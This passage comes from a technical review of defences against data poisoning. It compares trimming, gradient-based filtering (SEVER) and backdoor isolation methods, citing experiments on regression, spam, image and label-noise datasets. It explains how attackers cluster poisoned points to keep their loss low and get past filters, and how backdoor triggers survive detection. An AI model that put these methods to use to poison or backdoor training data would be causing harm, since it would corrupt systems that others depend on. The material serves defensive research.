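The eight-point example badly violates this condition. Suppose its two poisoned points have truthful inputs at x = 12, and an attacker changed only their outputs, from 12 to 0. The search from the full fit still fails. If the intercept counts as an input that always equals 1, the two poisoned points have 8.6 times the total of the six clean points in one direction, and no rescaling changes that ratio. So clean inputs are not enough if a few of them have high leverage and the attacker can choose which points' outputs to corrupt. *Adaptive Hard Thresholding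 for Near-optimal Consistent Robust Regression* (2019) describes this problem more generally, saying that TORRENT stops at a wrong fit whenever refitting to the points closest to that fit gives the same fit again.

For normally distributed inputs, Bhatia and colleagues guarantee recovery only if β is below 1/65, or about 1.5 percent. In their experiments, TORRENT tolerated 40 percent corruption in a problem with 50,000 coefficients, and 70 percent in one where most of the true coefficients were zero. But they corrupted randomly chosen outputs by random amounts, and an attacker would choose both more carefully. Recovery also improved as the amounts grew, because large errors are easier to identify. The 50 percent limit applies here too, because an attacker who controls half the outputs can make them follow a different linear model exactly.

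With noisy outputs, the error bound of Bhatia and colleagues also has a floor proportional to σ, which doesn't shrink as the number of bad examples falls. *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models* (Awasthi, Kong and colleagues, 2022) proves a much better bound for nearly the same loop. Generalized linear models include linear regression, Poisson regression for counts and logistic regression for yes-or-no outcomes. The algorithm first drops the εn examples with the largest outputs in absolute value and sets all the coefficients to 0. It then alternates between keeping the (1 − 2ε)n examples most likely under the current model and refitting to them, until the likelihood hardly improves.

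The bounds below hold when only outputs are corrupt, extreme inputs are rare, ε is small and n is at least of order d/ε². They leave out constant factors, so the numbers show how the error scales with ε, not its actual size.

| Model | Error at most of order | ε = 1% | ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, noise σ | σ ε log(1/ε) | 0.05σ | 0.23σ |
| Poisson | ε exp(√log(1/ε)) | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| Binomial, m trials | ε √(log(m/ε) log(1/ε) / m) | 0.05 (m = 1) | 0.23 (m = 1) |

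In the linear case, no method can guarantee an error below order σε, so trimming is close to optimal. Binomial regression with one trial is logistic regression, so the theory also covers classifiers trained on flipped labels. However, the sample requirement of d/ε² comes to 10,000 examples per coefficient at ε = 1 percent, far more than the clinic with 60 records could supply.

Awasthi and colleagues similarly pair bad examples with omitted clean ones. They add that in a large, well-behaved sample, no small group of clean examples can shift an average very much. The bad examples that survive trimming fit at least as well as some such group, so their influence is small too. They also prove that any fit at which the algorithm stops is close to the truth. Under these conditions, one start is therefore enough, and there is no need to find the exact trimmed minimum.

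### Why corrupted inputs need a separate filter

In least squares, a point's influence on the fit is proportional to its residual times its input. Trimming limits the residual but not the input, so an attacker who can choose an extreme input can shift the fit a lot with a small residual. Awasthi and colleagues point out that the likelihood of the output is then no longer a guide to whether an example is corrupt. Following earlier work, they filter the inputs first and then trim. This gives the same error bounds as before, as long as the defender knows the covariance of the clean inputs.

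*Robust regression with covariate filtering* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2021) explains how such a filter works (covariates are the inputs). The defender must first rescale the data so that clean inputs have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in every direction. The filter then finds the direction in which the inputs vary most. If the variance there is well above 1, points far out along that direction are probably responsible, so the filter removes points at random, with higher probabilities for those further out. It repeats this until no direction has too much variance. The extra variance comes mainly from corrupt points, so on average the filter removes more corrupt points than clean ones.

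Pensia and colleagues tested filtering followed by LTS on 200 simulated examples with 40 coefficients and a true coefficient vector of length 1. They set the outputs of 20 examples to 200 and, in ten of those, also set every input to 10. They left the inputs of the other ten unchanged because otherwise a filter that caught every corrupt input would also have removed every corrupt output. Without a filter, LTS trimmed 30 examples, more than the number of corrupt ones, and still gave errors as large as 16. Filtering out 30 examples first reduced its errors considerably.

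The requirement to know the covariance is hard to meet without a clean reference set. In the eight-point example, the clean inputs have a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1.7, so an input of 12 is five standard deviations from the mean and easy to reject. A defender who calculates them from all eight points gets 5.6 and 4.0, which puts 12 only 1.6 standard deviations from the mean. The MCD could give a better estimate from contaminated data, but these proofs don't cover that step.

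Pensia and colleagues also consider inputs whose covariance is unknown but lies within fixed limits. They use Huber regression, which squares small residuals but penalises large ones only in proportion to their size. Its error then grows as √ε, compared with ε√log(1/ε) for normal inputs with a known covariance. At ε = 1 percent, ignoring constants, that is 0.10 against 0.02. Their guarantee for filtered LTS is weaker than for filtered Huber regression, and they don't know whether this reflects a limitation of LTS or of their proof.

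An input filter can also discard good leverage points, and it can't catch altered inputs that stay inside the bulk. In *Trimmed sample means for robust uniform mean estimation and regression*, Oliveira and Resende (2023) instead build a regression method from averages that leave out the largest and smallest values. Their error bound is the first to depend optimally on ε when an adversary can replace whole examples, but their experiments use a heuristic version of the method.

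### The label-noise experiments

Mislabelled data is the machine-learning problem closest to the theory, because the inputs stay clean. Shen and Sanghavi tested ITLM in 2018 on CIFAR-10, using a 16-layer network and two kinds of error. With systematic errors, all the mislabelled images of a class get the same wrong label, so every mislabelled car might be labelled an aeroplane. With random errors, each mislabelled image gets one of the nine wrong labels with equal probability. The table shows accuracy on correctly labelled test images, in percent.

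| Errors | Clean share | Training on everything | ITLM | Training on clean data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic | 60 | 62.03 | 81.01 | 90.14 |
| Systematic | 70 | 73.47 | 87.08 | 90.72 |
| Systematic | 80 | 80.17 | 89.34 | 91.33 |
| Systematic | 90 | 86.63 | 90.00 | 91.74 |
| Random | 30 | 49.58 | 64.74 | 85.78 |
| Random | 50 | 64.74 | 82.51 | 89.26 |
| Random | 70 | 73.60 | 88.23 | 90.72 |
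| Random | 90 | 86.13 | 90.33 | 91.74 |

With systematic errors and 60 percent clean labels, ITLM closed about two thirds of the gap between training on everything and training on the clean data alone. With random errors, it helped even when only 30 percent of the labels were right. This is consistent with the 50 percent limit, which applies to bad data that agree with one another. Random errors are spread across all the wrong labels, so each wrong label goes to less than 8 percent of a class's images and the right label is still the most common.

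ITLM also nearly matched the accuracy of methods that need verified data. With 60 percent of the labels clean, it reached 86.12 percent. A method that used 1,000 clean images to learn how to weight the training examples reached 86.92 percent, and another with 5,000 clean images reached 88.7 percent. Both of these methods used stronger networks, which scored about 96 percent when all the labels were right, compared with 92.40 percent for ITLM's network. With only 20 percent of the labels clean, ITLM's accuracy fell to 42.24 percent, and the method with 5,000 clean images did little better at 46.3 percent.

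These results depend on a good choice of α. Shen and Sanghavi knew the true clean share and set α five percentage points below it. They also tested worse guesses on a 5 percent sample of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With 30 percent clean labels and random errors, accuracy was 84.54 percent at the usual setting, 80.39 percent with α ten points too low and 68.00 percent with α fifteen points too low. Both low settings did worse than training on everything, which gave 80.87 percent. With 90 percent clean labels and systematic errors, the same low settings lowered accuracy by about two points, which again made ITLM less accurate than training on everything.

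All of these guesses were too low, which wastes clean data. A defender who underestimates the poison would set α too high, as with h = 7 in the eight-point example, and the accuracy tests don't cover that case. Shen and Sanghavi suggest choosing α by cross-validation, trying several values and comparing the results on held-out examples. But without clean data, the held-out labels contain the same errors as the rest.

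Another of their experiments measured the purity of the selected set, which accuracy doesn't reveal. They trained an image generator on a mixture of handwritten digits, which were the clean data, and pictures of clothing. They ranked the images by the loss of the discriminator, the part of the system that learns to tell real images from generated ones. When 70 percent of the images were digits, the share of digits in the selected set rose to 78 percent after one round and 97 percent after five. When 60 percent were digits, the algorithm was filtering out the digits and keeping the clothing by the fifth round, even though digits were the majority and nobody had designed the clothing pictures to deceive the filter. As in the eight-point example, repeated trimming made a bad start worse.

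### Small-loss selection in 2025 and 2026

Researchers who work on wrong labels still use the idea. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) describes the small-loss criterion as widely adopted and lists several variants and alternatives. One variant adds a second term to the usual loss before ranking the examples. Some alternatives compare an example with its neighbours in the network's internal representation, while others look for disagreement between models trained in different ways. Many of the newer methods must evaluate the whole training set before every pass through it, which takes a lot of computation for large datasets.

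*Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* (2025) uses loss differently, to select data for fine-tuning language models. It looks for the training subset that would give a model the lowest loss on a separate holdout set. Trying every subset would take far too much computation, so the method estimates how much each example helps. The holdout set is too small to train on without overfitting, but it defines what counts as good data. A team would have to trust that set, since poisoned examples in it could lead the method to select more of them.

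*Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) is about small models that learn to find names in text from labels written by a large language model. Its method adjusts the loss separately for different types of labelling error and discards no data. The adjustment worked best when it matched the mistakes the labelling model made, and measuring those mistakes requires a small set of clean labels. The tests covered only English text and two models, neither of which generates text. They showed no single pattern of mistakes, so a team that switched to a different labelling model would probably have to check some labels by hand again.

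## Attacks that give poisoned points low loss

An attacker who expects the defender to rank examples by loss can design poisoned points to have low loss. Nobody had designed the clothing pictures to deceive Shen and Sanghavi's algorithm when it kept them and filtered out the digits. Koh and colleagues raised a spam classifier's error from 3 percent to 24 percent by adding three poisoned emails for every hundred clean ones, even though the defender filtered the data before training.

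### Five filters fitted to poisoned data

Koh and colleagues model poisoning as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker sees the clean training data and the test data, knows how the defender trains, and adds the poisoned examples. The defender sees only the combined data, scores each example by how anomalous it looks, discards the highest-scoring 5 percent of each class, and trains on the rest. They deliberately give the attacker the advantage, because a defence that relies on the attacker's ignorance fails once the attacker learns more.

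The defender trains a linear support vector machine (SVM), which computes a weighted sum θᵀx of an example's features x and predicts +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. For an example with true label y, the hinge loss is max(0, 1 − yθᵀx). The loss is zero when the classifier is right by a clear margin (yθᵀx ≥ 1), and it grows linearly as yθᵀx falls below 1.

The five filters use different scores:

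- The L2 filter measures an example's distance from the average of its class, called the centroid.
- The slab filter measures that distance only along the line joining the two centroids.
- The loss filter trains a model on the whole dataset, poison included, and uses each example's loss.
- The SVD filter finds the few directions that account for most of the variation in the data and measures how far an example lies outside them.
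- The nearest-neighbour filter measures the distance to an example's fifth-nearest neighbour.

The loss filter is a single round of trimming. It fits a model on all the data, drops the 5 percent of each class with the highest loss, and refits once. All five filters must estimate what normal data look like from a dataset that contains the poison. Koh and colleagues ran each filter separately and counted an attack as successful only if it substantially raised the error against all five.

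### Why points that agree get low loss

If several poisoned points lie close together, a model that fits one of them fits them all. It therefore gains more from accommodating the group than from accommodating an isolated point. For least squares, the effect has an exact formula. Suppose that a fit to the clean data misses some point by r. If an attacker adds k copies of that point and the defender refits, each copy has a residual of

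r / (1 + kv),

where v is the leverage of the point, a measure of how far its inputs lie from the clean inputs relative to their spread.

In the eight-point example, the true line misses (12,0) by 12, and v is about 4.3. A single poisoned point there would have a residual of 2.3. Two would each have a residual of 1.25, and five would each have a residual of 0.5. This works only if the poisoned points pull the line in the same direction. If the attacker placed one point at (12,0) and another at (12,24), their pulls would cancel and both would keep residuals of 12.

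A tight group of poisoned points also gets past the nearest-neighbour filter, because its members are one another's neighbours, and it tends to get past the SVD filter by pulling one of the main directions towards itself. The L2 and slab filters are harder to get past this way because 3 percent of the data can hardly move a centroid, so the attacker has to keep the poisoned points within those filters' limits.

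Koh and colleagues prove that grouping poisoned points does not limit the damage an attacker can do to a two-class SVM or logistic regression. If an attacker can make the defender learn certain weights with m points that the filter allows, then at most m allowed points in two locations, one per class, produce the same weights. The theorem assumes that the filter allows a fixed region for each class and that each region is convex, meaning that it contains every point on a straight line between any two of its points.

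The theorem allows fractional copies of a point, which real datasets don't contain. It also assumes the allowed region is fixed, but the defender fits the filter to the poisoned data. Koh and colleagues argue that this usually helps the attacker, because a filter tends to accept a group of points that influenced its fit. Removing exact duplicates wouldn't help the defender much, since a little random noise makes the copies different.

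The theorem shows that the attacker loses nothing by grouping points, but it doesn't show that a harmful attack exists. A harmful attack requires a wrong model that makes many errors on test data but still fits the clean training data fairly well. If it fitted the clean data much worse than the right model, 3 percent of poison could not outweigh the difference. There must also be allowed points that the wrong model fits well and the right model fits badly. These points pull training towards the wrong model. Their loss falls as the trained model gets closer to the wrong one, and the defender sees only the low loss at the end of training.

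### Results on four datasets

The table shows the error that each attack caused against whichever of the five filters limited it most.

| Dataset | Training examples | Features | Error without poison | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron spam | 4,137 | 5,116 | 2.9% | 23.7% |
| IMDB film reviews | 25,000 | 89,527 | 11.9% | 29.2% |
| Dogfish (photographs of dogs and fish) | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.3% | 8% |
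| MNIST, 1 versus 7 | 13,007 | 784 | 0.7% | little change |

The figures for the two text datasets come from the strongest of three attacks. Those for the two image datasets come from the first attack, which was slower and somewhat weaker. On Enron, the first attack raised the error to 13 percent with only 1 percent poison.

The loss filter did help somewhat. An older version of the strongest attack, which ignored loss, caused only 10 percent error on Enron when the defender used the loss filter, so attackers have to plan for this filter specifically. The filter also lowered the error on Enron by a few percentage points against the first attack, which relied on grouping alone to evade it. This was partly because word counts must be whole numbers, and rounding them gave some poisoned emails a high loss.

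The loss filter did best when the attacker was wrong about the defender's model. The attacks assumed that the defender would find the exact minimum of the hinge loss. In one test, the defender instead made a single pass through the data with stochastic gradient descent, the usual approximate training method, and in another the defender used the logistic loss. All three attacks still worked against the other four filters, but the loss filter reduced the damage significantly. Changing the model changes the losses, so an attacker who doesn't know the model can't be sure which points it will fit. Koh and colleagues recommend that attackers allow for this by leaving a wider margin, so the filter's advantage may not last.

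### Why some datasets resist

A year earlier, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, had calculated an upper limit on the damage that any attack could do to these datasets. It applies to a defender who filters the data and then minimises a convex loss, such as the hinge loss. With ε as the number of poisoned points per clean point, the defender's average test loss is at most about

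min over θ of [ average clean loss under θ + ε × (largest loss of any allowed point under θ) ].

The defender's model fits the combined data at least as well as any other choice of weights. If one model fits the clean data well and gives every allowed point a low loss, the defender's model must also have a low loss, whichever allowed points the attacker picks. The limit is approximate because it assumes that test loss is close to training loss and that the filter discards no clean examples that matter much. Computing it requires the clean data, so a defender can use it to assess a type of defence in advance but not to certify a dataset that may already be poisoned.

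Steinhardt and colleagues combined the L2 and slab filters and first tested them with the true centroids. Even with 30 poisoned points per hundred clean ones, no attack they tried raised the error above 4 percent on images of the digits 1 and 7 or of dogs and fish, where the certified limits were 7 and 10 percent respectively. On IMDB reviews, adding 3 percent poisoned points raised the error from 12 to 23 percent. The digits form well-separated groups, so points that pass the filters can do little harm. The IMDB data have tens of thousands of word features, many of them unrelated to whether a review is favourable, and these enlarge the region the filters allow without moving the classes further apart.

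A real defender has to estimate the centroids from poisoned data, which made the same filters much weaker. Both image datasets remained certifiably safe with up to 5 percent poison. With 30 percent, the poison shifted the centroids and rotated the slab, so the filter accepted points far outside its original limits. The error rose to 40 percent on the digits and 22 percent on the dogs and fish.

### TRIM and the case for a better fit

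A defender of trimming could argue that the loss filter was an unfair test. The filter ranks the examples only once, using a single fit that masking can distort, whereas least trimmed squares searches for a better fit.

The best evidence for this reply comes from *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018), which introduces TRIM, a defence for linear regression. TRIM first fits a model to a random subset of the training data with as many points as the clean data, then repeats the concentration step until the loss stops changing. It can also include a penalty on large coefficients.

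TRIM was tested on drug doses, loan interest rates and house prices, with poisoning rates of 4 to 20 percent. On the house prices, one attack raised the mean squared error of a penalised linear model by a factor of 60. Using Huber regression as a defence made the error more than three times as large as it was with no defence. RANSAC, which fits random subsets and looks for one that leaves few outliers, still had an error 4.7 times that of the unpoisoned model. TRIM came within 1 percent of the unpoisoned error for both models compared, on all three datasets.

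TRIM also has a worst-case bound, which is simplest without the penalty. Let n be the number of clean points, αn the number of poisoned points, and L the mean squared error of the best fit to the clean data. TRIM could keep exactly the n clean points, so the smallest possible trimmed sum is at most nL. Any set of n points includes at least (1 − α)n clean ones, and their squared residuals under the best trimmed fit add up to at most nL. The mean squared error on the clean points it keeps is therefore at most L/(1 − α), or 1.25L when α is 20 percent.

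This bound applies only to the exact minimum, and TRIM may stop at a worse fit. It also doesn't cover the clean points that the fit leaves out, which can be up to a fifth of all clean points when α is 20 percent. Jagielski and colleagues argue that a large subset of the clean data should have about the same error as the rest. But the model fits the omitted points worst, so a dosing model could satisfy the bound and still be badly wrong for an unusual group of patients.

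They also argue that any poison TRIM keeps must be close to the clean data and so can't do much harm. *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) relies on similar reasoning for a rival defence, which compares randomly drawn groups of points and favours those with the smallest error. The reasoning is sound for points with modest leverage and small residuals under the right model, but the attacks on Enron show that it fails for points with small residuals under a model they have already distorted. A defender who sees only the fitted model can't tell which case applies.

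TRIM's good results also depend on knowing how many points are poisoned. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) poisoned three datasets at 4 percent and gave TRIM estimates of the poisoned share between 0 and 10 percent. Test error rose when the estimate was too low, because poison stayed in the data, and when it was too high, because TRIM removed useful clean points. Their version, iTrim, searches for the poisoned share, and they report that it was effective against the attacks they considered on 26 datasets.

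Their main attack used 2 percent poison on the drug-dose data, about the share of that dataset that an average contributor supplied. The median error of seven models rose from 8.49 to 11.07, but the error of Huber regression rose only from 8.40 to 8.46. Huber regression had failed badly against the attacks of Jagielski and colleagues, so a defence's performance against one attack is a poor guide to its performance against another.

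These results don't show how well TRIM works against an attacker who plans for it. Jagielski and colleagues optimised their attacks against an undefended model. Wen and colleagues devised an attack that causes larger errors with the same amount of poison, but it also targets an undefended model. The attack of Müller and colleagues uses no information about the model. Koh and colleagues found that even simple filters stopped attacks designed without filters in mind, so TRIM's success is encouraging but not strong evidence of security.

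### SEVER and the direction of the gradients

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, use a different score. The gradient of an example's loss describes how strongly, and in which direction, that example pushes the model's parameters. In least squares it is proportional to the residual times the input. Poisoned points can shift a model substantially only if their gradients are large and point in similar directions. SEVER therefore

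1. trains the model on the current examples,
2. computes each example's gradient and subtracts the average gradient,
3. finds the direction in which the gradients vary most,
4. scores each example by its squared gradient along that direction, and
5. removes the highest-scoring examples and starts again.

In the eight-point example, the two poisoned points have the fifth and sixth largest losses under the least-squares line. They rank second and third by SEVER's score, behind the clean point (6,6). Agreement between poisoned points lowers their loss but also makes their gradients line up, which SEVER's score is designed to detect.

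If the gradients of the clean examples have variance at most σ² in every direction, SEVER finds parameters where the true average gradient is at most of order σ√ε, plus any error from the training itself. For convex problems, this means the model is nearly optimal. The bound doesn't grow with the number of features, unlike the harm that poison can do to many older robust methods.

Diakonikolas and colleagues compared SEVER with several other filters, including one that ranked examples by loss. They ran every filter for several rounds, refitting the model and removing more points each time, so the loss filter had more chances than the one Koh and colleagues used, but it still failed. In simulated regression data with 10 percent outliers, the outliers' losses lay well inside the range of the clean points' losses, so no cut-off could have separated them. Most of the older methods did worse than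 removing nothing because they removed mainly clean points, which increased the influence of the poison. Repeated trimming is therefore not enough when it starts from a fit to all the data.

The researchers used the method of Koh and colleagues to generate attacks on the Enron emails. With 1 percent poison, the worst attack on SEVER caused an error of 7.3 percent, while the worst attacks on the other methods caused errors between 13.4 and 20.5 percent. With 3 percent poison, SEVER's error stayed below 7 percent in 42 of 48 attacks but reached 13.5 percent in the worst case. In the six bad cases, the classifier had labelled some poisoned emails correctly, so they had no loss and no gradient. SEVER could detect them only after removing other poisoned emails. A third round of removal brought the error down to 7.4 percent or less in all six cases, but the researchers added it after seeing these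 attacks succeed, and a real defender would not know how many rounds to run.

They also adjusted the number of emails removed because the classes are unequal. Only about 30 percent of the Enron training emails are spam, and the first attack of Koh and colleagues labels most of its poison as spam. At 3 percent poison, about 87 poisoned emails have that label, but a filter that drops 5 percent of each class removes only about 66 emails labelled as spam. Even a perfect ranking would have left about 20 poisoned emails in the data, so part of the failure on Enron was due to the cut-off and not to the scores.

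Diakonikolas and colleagues looked for attacks that hurt SEVER. In regression they tuned their own attack against it, and the error remained small. On Enron they picked the most harmful of many existing attacks, but these attacks don't take SEVER's score into account. Koh and colleagues called SEVER promising and left attacking it to future work.

### Would a high-breakdown fit have resisted?

These experiments don't include a trimmed fit with many small random starts, which classical statistics recommends. Its guarantees would not have covered the datasets where the attacks did the most damage. The breakdown argument requires the clean points to determine all the coefficients, but Enron has more features than emails, and IMDB has more than three times as many features as reviews. Many different linear models can then fit nearly all the training data, including the poison, so the trimmed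 loss doesn't distinguish between them. A penalty on large weights selects one, but not necessarily the right one. MNIST has enough examples, but at 3 percent poison, a random start of 784 images would contain no poison only about once in 12 billion draws.

Even so, trimming might have worked on Enron. Trimming chooses the wrong model only if that model's total loss without the clean emails it fits worst is lower than the right model's total loss without the poison. If a model misclassified a quarter of the clean training emails, most of those errors would still count toward its loss after 5 percent of the emails were discarded. Koh and colleagues found that stronger penalties on large weights generally made the attacks more harmful, and they infer that the attacks don't depend on overfitting. If so, the poisoned classifier probably misfits many clean training emails as well as test emails,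 and the right model would have the smaller trimmed loss, though the defender would still have to find that model by searching over thousands of weights.

Neural networks complicate the arguments for both attack and defense. The attacks of Koh and colleagues assume that the attacker and the defender can find the exact minimum of the training loss, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network. A flexible model may also fit both the clean and the poisoned data. Müller and colleagues observe that nonlinear models can fit poison in a remote region without changing their other predictions. This defeats an attack on overall accuracy, but a backdoor attack needs the model to fit the poison while leaving its other predictions unchanged.

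*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) tested filtering by loss against clean-label attacks that aim to make a network misclassify one chosen image. Of 500 poisoned pictures from one such attack on CIFAR-10, only 8 percent were responsible for its success when the network trained from scratch. Dropping the examples with the highest loss removed many clean pictures and missed too many of the harmful ones. The gradients of these harmful pictures became isolated from one another early in training, so Yang and colleagues remove isolated examples, whereas SEVER looks for gradients that point in similar directions.

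## Early loss and held-out loss as alternative signals

Once a neural network has fitted both clean and poisoned examples, a low loss does little to distinguish them. Some researchers think loss is still the right thing to measure, but early in training, when the network has learned only some of the examples, or under a model that did not train on the example being measured. Both approaches have produced strong results against backdoors. But two well-known experiments with early loss contradict each other. Poisoned images had higher losses than clean ones in one experiment and lower losses in the other.

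### Two opposite findings about backdoored images

Shen and Sanghavi tested their trimming algorithm on backdoored versions of CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten equal classes. For each version, they put a small X-shaped or L-shaped watermark on 250 images from one class (0.5 percent of the dataset) and relabelled them as another class. Early in training, the network was less accurate on these images than on the clean ones.

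They therefore ran four short rounds of training, keeping the 98 percent of images with the smallest losses each time, and then trained fully once. After ordinary training, the network gave the attacker's label to between 96.3 and 98.1 percent of watermarked test images, depending on the version. With trimming, the figure was between 0.1 and 1.3 percent, and accuracy on normal test images stayed at about 90 percent. Trimming removed little clean data, since each round dropped only about 1,000 images, though at least 750 of them were clean. Without the short rounds the defence performed poorly, presumably because the network had already fitted the watermarked images by the time it ranked them.

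Li and colleagues found the reverse when they developed Anti-Backdoor Learning. They poisoned 10 percent of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks in turn. With every attack, the average loss of the poisoned images fell faster than that of the clean ones, and for six attacks the poisoned images' loss was almost zero after two epochs (passes through the data). They argue that this is a basic weakness of backdoors, because a trigger has to be easy to learn or the attack fails, whereas some clean images take many epochs to learn.

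The two experiments call for opposite filters. Removing the lowest-loss examples would discard mostly clean images in the first experiment, and removing high-loss examples would leave all the poison in the second.

### What decides the order

A mislabelled image with a trigger has a high loss until the network learns the trigger, and a low loss afterwards. How its loss ranks against that of clean images therefore depends on whether the network learns the trigger before or after the clean classes. Both teams measured loss early in training, so stopping time alone is unlikely to explain the contradiction between their results.

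The number of images that share a trigger is a more promising explanation, since Li and colleagues used 20 times as many. With 0.5 percent poison, a batch of 256 images, a common size, contains 1.3 poisoned images on average, and more than a quarter of batches contain none. At 10 percent, the average is about 26 per batch, and they all train the network towards the same rule. Least squares behaves similarly, because each extra copy of a poisoned point lowers the residuals of the other copies.

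The best evidence comes from *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which compares 20 attacks and 32 defences. In most of its tests on CIFAR-10, the loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones, and faster still with more poisoned images or a stronger trigger. Wu, Chen and colleagues also measured gradients for one attack. At every poisoning rate, the gradients of the poisoned images were larger and more similar to one another than those of the clean images. But when only 0.1 percent of the images (50) were poisoned, their combined gradient was too weak to dominate training.

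Wu and colleagues also ran Anti-Backdoor Learning, which isolates the 500 images with the lowest losses, against an attack that adds a trigger to images but leaves their correct labels in place. None of the 500 isolated images was poisoned when the poisoning rate was 5 percent, but all of them were when it was 10 percent. The two tests may differ in more than the number of poisoned images. The attack alters only images of the target class, which makes up exactly a tenth of CIFAR-10. If the percentages refer to the whole dataset, then at 10 percent every image in that class carried the trigger, and the network could recognise the class by the trigger alone.

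The type of trigger matters as well as the number of images. BadNets, which uses a small patch, was an exception in tests by Wu and colleagues. The loss fell more slowly on its poisoned images than on clean ones, even though the network eventually learned the backdoor well. They suspect the cause is data augmentation, which randomly alters images during training and can damage a small patch. Li and colleagues switched augmentation off while they measured losses, and their network learned the BadNets patch quickly.

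Li and colleagues point out that Shen and Sanghavi studied only simple BadNets-type attacks. But that can't settle the matter either, because BadNets images had low losses in Li and colleagues' own experiment.

| Experiment on CIFAR-10 | Poisoned images | Trigger | Early loss of the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Sanghavi | 250 | Small watermark, wrong label | Higher than clean |
| Li and colleagues | 5,000 | Nine types | Lower than clean |
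| Wu and colleagues, BadNets | Several rates | Small patch, wrong label | Falls more slowly than clean |
| Wu and colleagues, correct labels | 2,500 | Altered image, correct label | None among the 500 lowest |
| Wu and colleagues, correct labels | 5,000 | Altered image, correct label | All of the 500 lowest |

Anti-Backdoor Learning also worked when only 1 percent of CIFAR-10 (500 images) carried a BadNets patch, reducing the attack's success rate from 99.5 to 3.0 percent. This counts against the explanation that the number of poisoned images alone decides the order. Shen and Sanghavi used 250 such images, so the order would have to reverse somewhere between 250 and 500.

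The most likely explanation is that both the number of poisoned images and the ease of learning the trigger matter, and that augmentation makes some triggers harder to learn. This is an inference, because the experiments differ in several ways and none of the teams repeated the watermark attack with 250, 500 and 5,000 images while keeping everything else the same.

A defender who knows neither the number of poisoned images nor the trigger can't tell which end of the ranking to distrust. Removing both ends might not help, because an attacker could look for a number of poisoned images at which poisoned and clean losses fall at about the same rate.

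### Isolating some of the poison and unlearning it

Li and colleagues explain why stopping after a few epochs and deleting the images with the lowest losses doesn't work. Poisoned images' losses fall very fast on average, but some are still high at that point, so this method misses those images. Several attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images, so the few that remain can be enough. Waiting longer doesn't help, because by about epoch 20 many clean images have low losses too.

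Anti-Backdoor Learning deals with the second problem by stopping the clean losses from falling too far. For the first 20 epochs it replaces each loss ℓ with

sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ, where γ = 0.5.

A loss of 0.5 means the network gives the recorded label a probability of about 61 percent. Above that threshold, training lowers the loss as usual, but below it the training objective changes sign, so training pushes the loss back up. The losses of clean images tend to stay near the threshold, while those of poisoned images drop so quickly that they fall below it. The method then isolates the 1 percent of images with the lowest losses.

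This step makes a large difference. With 10 percent BadNets poison and no threshold, only 26 percent of the isolated CIFAR-10 images were poisoned, better than the 10 percent expected by chance but too low to be useful. The figure was 21 percent on a subset of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, and 89 percent on GTSRB, a collection of traffic sign images. With the threshold, it was 100 percent on all three.

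The isolated set contains only a tenth of the poison, so deleting it achieves little. When Li and colleagues deleted it and retrained the network from scratch, the attack still succeeded every time. Their method keeps the isolated images and uses them to undo the backdoor. It first trains normally on all the data for 60 epochs to recover accuracy. For the last 20 epochs it minimises

(average loss on the other images) − (average loss on the isolated images).

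The minus sign makes the network worse at predicting the attacker's label for the isolated images. Because all the poisoned images link the same kind of trigger to the same class, breaking the link for 500 of them can break it for the other 4,500. Against BadNets, this cut the attack's success rate from 100 to 3 percent.

Anti-Backdoor Learning reduced the average success rate of ten attacks on CIFAR-10 from 97.7 to 7.7 percent, and accuracy on clean images was slightly higher than without a defence. The best of three competing methods, which used a small set of clean images to repair the network, reduced the success rate to 20.4 percent. On a dataset with no poison, Anti-Backdoor Learning lowered accuracy by 0.7 points.

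The defense worked less well against triggers that vary or that blend into the whole image, and three of these still succeeded 16 to 30 percent of the time. With half of the data poisoned, it still kept the success rates of four attacks between 5 and 27 percent. With 70 percent poisoned, two of the four succeeded more than 60 percent of the time.

Li and colleagues note that an attacker might evade the defence by keeping the losses of poisoned images high, but they say nobody yet knows how to do this without controlling the training. A result from Wu and colleagues suggests that an attacker may not need such a technique. With 5 percent poison, the defence isolated 500 clean images and no poisoned ones, and unlearning clean images can't remove a backdoor.

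Even when every isolated image is poisoned, the remaining images are not a clean reference set. If 10 percent of the training set is poisoned, 4,500 of the 49,500 remaining images are poisoned, or about 9 percent.

### Five rankings and four attacks

Zeng and colleagues wanted a clean reference set, so they tested whether existing rankings could supply one. From poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, they selected the 100 images in each class that each method rated least suspicious. The methods used these scores:

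- Distance from the class average measures how far an image's pixels are from the mean of its class.
- Distance from a reconstructed image replaces that mean with a typical image of the class, which the defender recovers from a trained network.
- The spectral score measures how far an image's internal representation lies along the direction in which the representations vary most.
- Early loss is the loss during the first five epochs. Following Li and colleagues, it treats the lowest losses as the most suspicious.
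- Self-influence estimates how strongly an image affects the training loss.

The table gives the purity of the 100 images selected from the class the attacker targeted, in percent.

| Attack | Random choice | Class average | Reconstructed image | Spectral | Early loss | Self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats labelled as dogs | 83.3 | 92 | 93.3 | 82.7 | 69.0 | 72.0 |
| Narcissus (backdoor, correct labels) | 90 | 90 | 0.0 | 94.0 | 82.0 | 88.3 |
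| Poison Frogs (feature collision) | 90 | 90 | 72.7 | 87.0 | 92.4 | 91.7 |
| BadNets | 66.7 | 63 | 62.0 | 76.0 | 67.0 | 70.3 |

A method that does best against one attack can fail completely against another. Distance from a reconstructed image gave the purest selection when cats were labelled as dogs, but against the Narcissus attack, every image it selected from the target class was poisoned.

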